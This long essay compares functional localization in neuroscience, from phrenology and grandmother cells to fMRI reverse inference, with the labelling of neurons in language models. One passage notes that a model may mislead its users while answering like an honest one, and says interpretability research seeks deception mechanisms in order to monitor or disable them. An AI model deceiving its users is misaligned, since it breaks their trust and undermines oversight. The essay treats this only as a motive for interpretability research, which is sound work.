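# Functional localization in neuroscience and the labelling of neurons in language models

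## What it means to locate a function, in a brain and in a language model

Functional localization is the assignment of a function to a particular part of a system, such as speech to a patch of the left frontal lobe or the recognition of French to one unit of a language model. Neuroscientists have argued for two centuries about how far the brain's functions can be localized. Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, took up the question much later and have far better access to the systems they study. Their typical finding, "this neuron is for X", has the same form as the neuroscientist's, and in both fields it can mean several different things.

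### From phrenology to single cells

The Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) divided the surface of the brain into 27 areas, each with its own faculty, and his pupil Johann Spurzheim raised the number to 37, according to *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgical techniques. The faculties included memory and parental love. Gall believed that the bumps on a person's skull showed how these faculties were distributed, a doctrine that became known as phrenology.

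Pierre Flourens, a French physiologist, set out to refute Gall by experiment. He cut away the cerebral hemispheres of a pigeon layer by layer and found that sight weakened with each cut, and that when it vanished, so did hearing and every other faculty. He concluded in 1824 that the hemispheres work as a single organ, although he assigned movement to the cerebellum and the vital functions to the medulla. Tizard (1959), in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, points out that Flourens must have removed more than the hemispheres, and that infection and swelling must have spread the damage further. His view nevertheless remained orthodox for about forty years, which Tizard attributes partly to crude technique and partly to the prevailing belief that the mind is an indivisible substance.

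Opinion swung back after a single autopsy. Broca's *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction* (1861) described the brain of a man who had died at fifty-one after twenty-one years without speech. The oldest and most extensive damage was in the middle of the left frontal lobe, and Broca named that lesion as the cause, in a passage that Live Science quotes. The evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, the man had had epilepsy since youth, and the neurologist Pierre Marie later objected that the damage to the left hemisphere was extensive and the examination of the patient inadequate. Broca had also reached his conclusion without dissecting the brain, though *Broca's aphasiacs* reports that modern imaging of his first two patients' brains has partly vindicated him.

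For the next thirty years physiologists mapped the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by cutting pieces out and applying electric current. Many of the maps were wrong. David Ferrier placed the centre for vision in the angular gyrus, well in front of its true position, probably because he had unknowingly cut the fibres that carry visual signals to the back of the brain.

In work published in 1929, the American psychologist Karl Lashley brought measurement to the dispute by running fifty rats through mazes before and after removing parts of their cortex. Their performance fell roughly in proportion to the amount of tissue he removed, and the location of the tissue made little difference. He derived two principles from these results. Equipotentiality holds that no part of the rat's cortex has special significance for maze learning, and mass action holds that the more cortex a rat has, the faster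 and more accurately it learns. He did not apply these principles to every task, since only damage to the visual cortex disturbed a rat's ability to tell bright from dark. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), Lashley acknowledged that some of the losses might mean only that the cells for a habit are "widely and uniformly scattered", but he concluded from the results as a whole that memory belongs to the mass of tissue and not to any single cell.

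Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov each argued that Lashley's results with rats could arise even if the senses were perfectly localized. A rat can find its way by sight, touch and the feel of its own movements. If it loses one sense, it relies on the others, so a small lesion anywhere does little harm, while a large one does a lot because it removes several kinds of cue. Lashley responded with control experiments, such as removing the visual cortex of rats he had blinded before training. Later studies conflicted, and Tizard judged the matter unresolved.

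Tizard also described the argument she found behind most lesion studies of her day. If damage to one place produces a symptom, and the symptom represents the loss of a trait, then the trait must reside in that place. The argument works only if the mind divides into discrete traits and the brain into independent centres. A researcher who labels neurons in a language model similarly assumes that the model's work divides into parts with short English names, and that the boundaries between those parts match the boundaries between neurons.

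*Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* relates that Sperry worked under Lashley for five years but disagreed with him, arguing that individual neurons and connections have specific functions. The best-known evidence that individual cells do came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats. *The life of the cortical column* retells how their first success came by accident in 1958. They had spent hours showing spots of light to a cell that did not respond, but when they inserted a slide with a new spot into the projecting instrument, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the moving edge of the slide.

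Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, described 303 cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetized cats. They classed 233 of them as "simple". Light excited each simple cell in one region of the visual field and suppressed it in an adjacent region, with a straight boundary between the two. A narrow slit of light at the right angle made many of these cells respond strongly. Turning the slit by more than five to ten degrees usually reduced the response sharply or abolished it, and diffuse light over the whole field had almost no effect. Such sharp selectivity made it natural to ask whether there might be a grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept and is enough to represent it.

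### What brain imaging measures

Surgeons can rarely put electrodes into healthy people, so most evidence about the human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery but measures changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue receives extra oxygenated blood, which alters the local magnetic field, and the scanner records the change in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* put the finest voxels of 2004 at 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres, the size of a grain of rice, with about 150,000 of them in a brain. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel can represent a million or so brain cells. The signal is also slow, peaking four to five seconds after the stimulus (*Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*). In a typical experiment, a person lies still for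 thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again, and the researchers look for voxels with a stronger signal during the task.

A voxel can pass this test without performing the task. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reviews experiments that combined scanning with electrode recordings in monkeys. The blood signal reflected a region's input and internal processing more than the spikes, or nerve impulses, it sent out. In some cases the signal stayed at full strength when spiking was absent. Excitation and inhibition can rise together in a patch of cortex, which uses energy and draws blood without changing the patch's output. These limits come from the brain's circuitry, so Logothetis does not expect better scanners to remove them. He still rejected the charge that imaging is a "neophrenology" bound to fail, in a 2008 discussion excerpted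 that year in MindBlog's *Strengths and Limits of fMRI studies on the brain*. Concluding from an active region that a particular mental process is under way requires a further step, reverse inference, which has its own problems.

### A neuron in a language model

Measurements of language models don't have this kind of blur. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain and a separate electrode for each neuron. Researchers can also change any of the numbers they read.

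Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) a transformer holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, and they consist of neurons. If x is the residual stream at some token, a neuron does two things:

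a = f(u · x + b)

x becomes x + a v

Here u is the neuron's list of input weights, and u · x means that the neuron multiplies each number in the stream by the matching weight and adds up the results. The bias b shifts the total up or down. The function f is a nonlinearity, in the simplest case one that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its list of output weights, v, by a and adds that to the stream, as do all the other neurons in the layer. Training sets u, b and v, and they stay fixed when people use the model. (Most models rescale x before this step, and many recent ones use a gated version in which a is the product of two weighted sums, only one of which goes through f.)

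For example, a made-up neuron in a stream of three numbers has input weights u = (1, 0.5, −0.5), bias b = −0.5 and output weights v = (0, 4, −2). On a French sentence the stream holds x = (2, −1, 1). The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and adding the bias gives an activation of 0.5. The neuron adds 0.5 × (0, 4, −2) = (0, 2, −1), and the stream becomes (2, 1, 0). On an English sentence the stream holds (0, −1, 1). The weighted sum plus the bias is −1.5, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. Real streams hold thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same.

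A researcher who saw this pattern over many sentences might label the neuron "French text". A neuron label is a short description of what a neuron responds to or does. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, list reports of model neurons selective for sentiment, syntax, toxicity and position in a text, among other things.

People concerned with AI safety want neuron labels because a model's behaviour in tests may not show how it will behave elsewhere. For example, a model that misleads its users can give the same answer as an honest one, and any difference between them lies inside. Interpretability researchers want to find the mechanism of deception in language models so that they can control it, according to He and colleagues, who ask whether the intention to deceive sits in particular parts of a model or is spread throughout. With a reliable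 label on the right neuron, a developer could watch for deception or try to switch it off.

### What "this neuron is for X" can mean

The made-up neuron responds to French. Recording its activation on many texts is enough to establish this and to measure its selectivity, which is how much more it responds to French than to everything else.

A neuron can respond to French even if a high activation is poor evidence that a text is French. For example, it might also turn on for Portuguese and for recipes. Conversely, a neuron that is active on everything except French does not respond to French, but its inactivity indicates that a text is French. Neuroscientists test for this kind of information by decoding, and language model researchers test for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's internal activity.

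Neither result shows that the model needs the neuron. Researchers test this by removing the neuron, which in a model means setting its activation to zero or another fixed value (ablation), and seeing what the model can no longer do. In the example, the stream on the French sentence stays at (2, −1, 1) when the neuron is ablated. Its first number, the only one that differed between the French and English sentences, is unchanged, so later layers may handle French as well as before, much as Hunter's rat could find its way by touch when it could not see.

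Driving the neuron tests whether its activity is enough to produce French. Setting its activation to 0.5 on the English sentence changes the stream from (0, −1, 1) to (0, 1, 0), whereas the real French sentence gave (2, 1, 0). Whether the model now writes in French depends on what later layers do with the second and third numbers.

The made-up neuron does not compute whether the text is French, so the strongest claim about it would be false. Earlier layers had already put that information into the first number of the stream, and the neuron passed it on. To support a claim about computation, a researcher has to show that the neuron's inputs don't already carry the information in the same form and that its weights produce that form. Hubel and Wiesel had part of this evidence for the visual cortex. The cells that feed it have circular fields and respond about equally to a slit at any angle,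 so selectivity for angle must arise in the cortex, though a given cortical cell might receive it from a neighbour.

| Claim | Evidence in a brain | Evidence in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to X | Electrode recording or imaging while X is present and absent | Activations on many texts |
| X can be read from it | Decoding | A probe |
| The system needs it for X | Lesions | Ablation |
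| Driving it produces X | Electrical stimulation | Setting its activation by hand, or copying it from another text (activation patching) |
| It computes X | Comparison with the cells that feed it; wiring | Comparison with its inputs; its weights |

Researchers can be right about the claim in one row and wrong about the next. He and colleagues give the example of human deception. Imaging studies have found regions of the prefrontal cortex that are more active when people deceive, but neuroscientists still dispute whether those regions help cause the deception. The difference matters for safety because an alarm needs only the second row to be true, provided that false alarms and misses are rare, while a plan to stop deception by switching a neuron off depends on the third.

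### The 2020 proposal to study neurons one by one

AI researchers openly borrowed the neuroscientists' approach. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, proposed "an approach inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology" that treated individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious investigation. They studied InceptionV1, an image-classification network whose neurons take a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and set negative totals to zero. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights join the features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature, as they define it, is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, of which a single neuron is the simplest case.

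Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle, much as Hubel and Wiesel's cells respond to slits. They offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and described several of them as classic methods of visual neuroscience. They thought the arguments together met the standards of evidence that neuroscientists use. They also thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them on tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as angle, and on the importance of families of neurons.

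Olah and colleagues also reported neurons that were hard to label simply. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle similarity among the three. They called such neurons polysemantic and traced them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Four of the seven arguments concern what the curve neurons respond to. The researchers generated images that maximize a neuron's activation, collected the photographs that activate it most, drew artificial curves, and rotated images and saw one neuron in the family stop responding as the next started. The generated images establish a causal link, as Olah and colleagues say, but only from the picture to the neuron. Two more arguments concern computation. The researchers could read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, and when they set all the weights by hand to follow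 that procedure, the result behaved much like the original. The remaining argument is that neurons for circles and spirals in later layers take the curve neurons as input. None of the seven involves removing or activating a curve neuron and checking how the network then classifies the picture.

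## Recording single neurons: what they respond to

Long before Olah and colleagues studied curve neurons, brain recordings had led some neuroscientists to think that a single cell might represent a single person.

### The grandmother cell

The name "grandmother cell" began as a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon called Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears alive or stuffed, upside down, in a photograph or in a caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them, and Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells.

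*Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story and shows that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic units. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells at later stages of the visual system respond to more specific shapes, and Konorski supposed that this progression continues until single cells respond to faces, hands or places. He also knew of patients who could no longer recognize faces after damage to the underside of the temporal lobe. He therefore predicted that the units for one category lie together in one field of cortex, so that a lesion there would remove the ability to recognize the whole category.

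In his 1972 "neuron doctrine", the vision scientist Horace Barlow held that only a small proportion of neurons at the higher levels of the sensory system are active at any moment, and that each active one conveys a great deal. He rejected the grandmother cell because he thought one cell could not carry all the aspects of what a person sees. He proposed that a small group of "cardinal" cells does this, a name he chose because the Church has more cardinals than popes. He seems to have become more open to grandmother cells later, since Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes him as writing that they exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably".

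A grandmother cell responds to only one concept, but Gross's definition allows many duplicate cells, so losing one or two need not harm recognition. In the rival view, a distributed code, each cell responds somewhat differently, perhaps to wrinkles, white hair or several old women, and only the pattern across the group identifies one grandmother.

Lettvin's story also includes the claim that removing the cells removes the concept. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports that a search found no patient who had lost the ability to recognize just one highly familiar object, and counts this as evidence that such cells have no causal role. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if thousands of duplicate cells for a concept lie scattered among cells for other things, no stroke or injury would destroy all of them and spare their neighbours.

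Around 1970, Gross and his colleagues at MIT found cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that respond selectively to hands and faces, and for some time these were the best evidence for Konorski's idea. Gross points out that most of them do not meet the strict definition, because even the most selective face cells usually also respond, though more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

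Stronger candidates came from eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began, choosing the locations on medical grounds alone. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used fine wires at the electrode tips to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory.

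In a screening session, the experimenters showed the patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. They then took the pictures that had made at least one cell respond and found three to eight different views of each subject. In later sessions they showed about 89 pictures, each shown six times for one second at a time. A session lasted about half an hour.

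The researchers recorded 993 units over 21 sessions. A unit is either a single neuron (343 of them) or a signal from several neurons that the software could not separate (650). They counted a response only if the firing exceeded the unit's resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. By this test, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures they were tested on.

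Quian Quiroga and colleagues then tested whether each unit responded to a particular person or thing, or only to a particular picture. They scored each unit by the chance that a random picture of that person or thing excites it more than a random picture of something else. A score of 0.5 means no preference and 1 means perfect separation. They called a unit invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one units, about 5% of those recorded, were invariant. Of these, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

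The most famous unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with an average of nearly five spikes, and hardly at all for most of the other 80 pictures. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, which shares no visual features with her face. But only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person and that person's name.

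*The Value of Failure in Science* recounts how science writers soon connected these cells with Lettvin's grandmother cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already explained why they did not make that connection. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. In half an hour, the experimenters could also test only a tiny part of what a person can recognize. And if they could find a picture that excites a cell so quickly, the cell probably responds to other things too.

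### How many concepts one cell responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that last suspicion into an estimate. They defined a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things represented in the brain to which the neuron responds. If there are U such things, a grandmother cell has a = 1/U, while a cell in a fully distributed code has a = 1/2. Suppose an experimenter shows S pictures and the cell responds to s of them. If every value of a was equally plausible beforehand, the probability density for a is now

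p(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. For a cell that responded to one picture out of 88, the curve peaks at 1/88, or about 1.1%. If the patient can recognize 20,000 things, that is more than 200 of them.

A cell's response to a single picture is poor evidence that it is a grandmother cell. Suppose again that the patient can recognize 20,000 things and sees 88 of them, picked at random. The chance that these include the one thing a grandmother cell responds to is 88 in 20,000, or 0.44%. For a cell that responds to 100 things, the chance that they include exactly one of the 100 is 28%. The two cells would be indistinguishable in that session, because each would respond to just one picture. Unless the brain has about 65 times as many grandmother cells as cells of the second kind, a cell that responded to one picture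 is more likely to be one that also responds to 99 things the patient wasn't shown.

Waydo and colleagues' full calculation also accounted for the cells that never responded, which lowers the estimate. They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients and concluded that *a*, the fraction of pictures a cell responds to, most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%, with an average of 0.54%. An adult can recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about five million.

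The figures are rough, and a looser definition of a response, three standard deviations above rest, raised the average to 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that all cells have the same sparseness. At 0.54%, it predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the actual average was eight. Probably some cells responded to nothing and others responded to more pictures than the model predicts. Waydo and colleagues regarded their result as an upper bound, partly because electrodes miss cells that stay silent and partly because they had shown patients familiar things, which may evoke more responses. But even if the true sparseness were ten times lower, a typical cell would respond to five or more concepts.

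They also considered the possibility that the cells signal that something is familiar or recent. The relevant list would then contain only the few hundred things the memory system is currently tracking, and a cell might respond to just one or a few of them. Such a cell could temporarily look like a grandmother cell without being the brain's permanent representation of anyone.

### Responding to a thing and coding for it

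The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thought his colleagues had dismissed the hypothesis too quickly. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that highly selective cells fit models with a dedicated unit for each familiar word, face or object. He held that a cell might respond weakly to similar things and still code for only one, because the brain identifies that thing only when the cell's firing passes a threshold. Counting the things that excite a neuron therefore would not show whether it codes for only one of them.

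Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, objected that Bowers had never defined "codes for". The most sensible meaning they could find concerned where knowledge is stored, which they illustrated with a model of reading that McClelland had helped build. The model has one unit for each word. The letters of "blur" also partly activate the unit for "blue", so activity spreads over several units. But only the connections of the "time" unit hold the knowledge that "time" is a word, and the model no longer recognizes the word if that unit is deleted. Recordings of activity alone therefore cannot show where knowledge is stored, because activity can spread over several units even when the knowledge is in one place.

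Their model also shows that whether a code is local depends on which things it is taken to represent. One layer has a unit for each letter in each position, so it is a local code for letters. It is also a distributed code for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words.

Plaut and McClelland mainly questioned what should count as one thing and so get its own unit. People encounter most objects, such as a particular piece of toast, only once, and must recognize them from experience with similar ones. A dedicated unit would therefore have to stand for a class. But toast comes in many kinds, and however finely the theorist divides the classes, some situation will depend on a further distinction that the units don't represent. In a distributed code, similar things have overlapping patterns of activity, and experience adjusts the overlap.

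Bowers answered that the hypothesis covers only familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complained that critics keep refuting a version of the hypothesis that nobody holds. His example was Chang and Tsao (2017), who found that cells in the monkey's face areas respond to separate dimensions of facial appearance, and that about 200 cells together specify a face. Chang and Tsao took this to rule out cells for individuals. But the monkeys did not know the humans whose faces they saw, and no theory predicts a dedicated cell for a stranger.

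Bowers is right about that experiment, and his reply answers the argument about the single tulip. It is less effective against the argument about toast, which was already about classes and depends on where their boundaries are drawn. His suggestion that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all represent the same person is less convincing. As Plaut and McClelland point out, if a cell codes for one concept and has a sparseness of 0.2%, the person can recognize only 500 things. They add that the human recordings came from the hippocampus and its surroundings, whereas the hypothesis is about visual recognition. People who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally.

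Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, two of the scientists behind the recordings, joined the exchange with *Measuring Sparseness in the Brain* (2010). They praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together, but disagreed with several of his claims and argued that the distinctions between distributed, local and grandmother-cell codes are hard to apply to real data. The recordings support the conclusion that some cells in the human memory system are highly selective and respond to the same person in very different pictures, but they do not establish that any cell responds to only one person or thing.

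### The same neurons in artificial networks

In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI reported a neuron similar to the Halle Berry cell in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The neuron, which they described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, is in the part of CLIP that processes images. It responds to photographs of spiders, to pictures of the word "spider" and to Spider-Man, drawn or in costume. They compared such neurons directly with the cells that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found.

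Goh and colleagues could also check a neuron over its whole range of activation, which no one can do in half an hour at a bedside. One neuron responded most strongly to Donald Trump, in both photographs and caricatures. At lower activations it also responded to close associates such as Mike Pence, and its most negative activations came from unrelated subjects such as rap musicians and video games. They noted that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognize and represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps to represent Pence. CLIP's neurons thus resemble the human cells in their invariance and also in responding to more than one subject.

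Research on a language model showed the risk of mislabelling more clearly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single units of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that activated a unit most strongly and often found a common theme. But when they repeated the search in a different collection of text, the same unit seemed to stand for something else. Each theme was present in the top sentences, so anyone who had used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label.

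Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the narrow range of English sentences in ordinary text collections and to the way each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Within one region, the sentences furthest along a direction can resemble each other for reasons that do not hold in other regions. The illusion also appeared with weighted combinations of units, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not avoid it. The team recommended testing every label on several data sets.

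Plaut and McClelland discuss a monkey study in which one cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The cell might have been selective for that person, or for a feature that only that person had among the 27. More faces of the same kind would have helped only if they varied in a way that separated the person from the feature.

### Neurons that a list of texts cannot explain

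Some neurons in language models are hard to interpret until researchers examine their effect on the output. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that change the confidence of a model's next-word predictions without favouring any particular word.

These "entropy neurons" exploit the last step of a transformer. The model rescales the residual stream x to a standard length and then gives each possible next token a score by multiplying the result by that token's own list of weights, w. Leaving out constants, the score is

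score = (w · x) / |x|

where |x| is the length of x. An entropy neuron has large output weights, but they point in a direction to which hardly any token's weights are sensitive. When the neuron is active, w · x therefore stays almost the same for every token. The stream gets longer, however, and the division shrinks all the scores together.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which the model converts into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the stream, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens' ranking is the same, but the model is less certain. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in models of up to seven billion parameters. They confirmed the mechanism by holding the rescaling fixed, which removed much of the neurons' effect.

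They also described neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is, which moves the model towards or away from guessing frequent words. The texts that activate either sort of neuron might share no subject, since a model can be unsure about any subject. A researcher who relied on recording could easily label such neurons as having no clear meaning.

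### Putting a number on selectivity

Two 2026 studies tried to measure how close neurons come to being grandmother cells. Both examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, so their figures do not apply directly to language models. The "neurons" were the 192 numbers that each layer outputs for a patient, and the concepts were the diagnostic codes in hospital emergency records.

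*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) measured how much information each neuron's activation gives about each diagnosis. A neuron scored higher for a diagnosis when fewer other neurons gave as much information about it. Its selectivity for a diagnosis is that score divided by the sum of its scores for all diagnoses, so a perfect grandmother cell would get 1. Most neurons were not selective for any diagnosis. The highest value was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations in a model predicting transfers to intensive care. The most selective neurons reached statistical significance on only two of the four prediction tasks, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

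The follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), used the information itself as the score and tested it against shuffled diagnoses. Less than 1% of neurons were significantly informative and selective for a specific concept.

Both measures depend on the list of concepts. If a neuron scores 3 for one diagnosis and 1 for another, and those are the only two on the list, its selectivity is 3/4. Adding ten more diagnoses with a score of 0.2 each lowers it to 3/6, although the neuron is unchanged. In Knauer and colleagues' results, neurons likewise looked more selective for the 24 broad diagnostic groups than for the hundreds of narrower ones. A setting in the software now determines what counts as one thing, the question Plaut and McClelland raised, so a selectivity figure means little without the list of concepts used to calculate it.

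### What unlimited recording leaves open

A researcher can record every neuron in a language model on millions of texts, without a half-hour limit or an electrode that misses silent neurons. The researcher can therefore count how often a neuron responds in any given body of text, whereas Waydo and colleagues had to use probability theory to estimate how often neurons in the brain respond.

Someone still has to choose the texts used to test a neuron. A neuron that seems to respond to legal language in a collection of news articles may respond just as strongly to computer code, and adding more news articles will not reveal this. The BERT study shows that the error can persist even with a large amount of data if all of it comes from one source. Brain researchers have a rough idea of what an animal sees in its life, but people give language models almost any kind of text, including kinds that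 no test collection contains.

Researchers must also decide how strong a response must be to count. Waydo and colleagues' estimate more than doubled when they lowered the threshold from five standard deviations to three. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found a related effect in an image network when they used the images that most excited a neuron to predict which of two new images would excite it more. The predictions got worse as the new images produced less extreme activations, so the most exciting images were a poorer guide to the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Weaker responses also matter in the visual cortex. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites evidence that every firing rate carries information, and describes cells that encode both the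 features that excite them and those that suppress them.

In a transformer, even a weak activation changes the residual stream in proportion to its size. A neuron might have an activation of 8 on one token in 10,000, always in French text, and 0.5 on one token in ten, in texts of every sort. Over 10,000 tokens, the French activations would add up to 8 and the weak ones to about 500. The label "French text" would fit the neuron's strongest responses but describe less than 2% of its total output. Automatic labelling programs often start from the strongest responses, so they can make this mistake for thousands of neurons.

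## Inferring a function from activity: reverse inference and automatic neuron labels

Quian Quiroga and colleagues chose a picture and recorded how a cell responded. People who use such findings usually want to make a reverse inference, from the activity back to the mental process. Anyone who uses a neuron's label to infer from its activity what a language model is processing also makes a reverse inference.

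### Poldrack's argument

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in the discussion sections of imaging papers, and he included his own. The reasoning has three steps:

1. In the new study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In earlier studies, area Z was active when people used mental process X.
3. Therefore people use process X in task A.

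In one experiment, people playing an economic game could punish players who had cheated, and a brain region called the dorsal striatum became active when they punished someone. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of mother rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

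This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, because someone may have turned on a sprinkler. The three steps would be valid only if area Z were active during process X and at no other time. Evidence can be useful without being conclusive, however, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how useful it is:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) · P(X) / [P(Z | X) · P(X) + P(Z | not X) · P(not X)]

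P(X) is the prior, the probability before seeing the scan that process X is under way. P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability of X given that area Z is active. P(Z | X) is how often Z is active during X, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when X is not under way. Dividing P(Z | X) by P(Z | not X) gives the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds on X by this factor gives the posterior odds. If the odds on X were 1 to 4 before the scan and the Bayes factor is 2, they are 2 to 4 afterwards.

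Poldrack took the inference from activity in Broca's area to language as a test case. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons with reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in the left frontal lobe.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

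The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (0.191) and in 199 of 2,353 others (0.0846). The Bayes factor is 0.191 / 0.0846, or about 2.3, so activity in the area raises the probability of language from a prior of 0.50 to 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and anything higher is strong.

The figure of 0.69 depends on the prior of 0.50. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language, and with that as the prior, the posterior is 166/365, or 45%. Most of the comparisons that activated the area therefore did not involve language. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, repeats the 0.69 without mentioning the prior, which makes it look like a fixed property of Broca's area.

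Poldrack expected priors to be low in practice, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task was not designed to engage. Other evidence can raise the prior. For instance, Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that people respond emotionally to dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. They also found that people took longer to call such an act appropriate than to call it inappropriate. If the delay reflects an emotional conflict, it supports the same conclusion without relying on the scan.

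### Smaller regions and single neurons

Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The Bayes factor was 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube, 2.4 for a 12-millimetre cube and 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube. The piece of cortex that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the same volume as a 28-millimetre cube, so many everyday reverse inferences probably have Bayes factors near the low end of this range.

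Geometry explains part of this trend. A cube that enclosed the whole brain would contain some activity in every study, so its Bayes factor would be 1. A smaller cube includes less neighbouring tissue with other functions. Even a 4-millimetre cube holds millions of cells, which may differ greatly from one another, so we might expect single neurons to have the highest Bayes factors.

Many neurons probably have a high Bayes factor, but such a neuron can still be a poor sign of any one thing. Suppose a patient recognizes 20,000 things, each equally likely to appear, and a cell responds to 100 of them, including Jennifer Aniston, in line with Waydo and colleagues' estimate. The cell always fires for her, and it fires for 99 of the 19,999 other things, or 0.5%. The Bayes factor is about 200, far above the threshold for strong evidence. Yet when the cell fires, the probability that the patient is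 looking at Aniston rises only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. A more specific conclusion has a lower prior, which can cancel the gain from a more selective cell. And if one cell responds to several unrelated things, narrowing the location further will not separate them.

### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Poldrack's database covered only part of the literature. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) introduced a much larger one, Neurosynth, in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*. Their software collects brain coordinates and words from published imaging papers and calculates which words are associated with activity at which locations.

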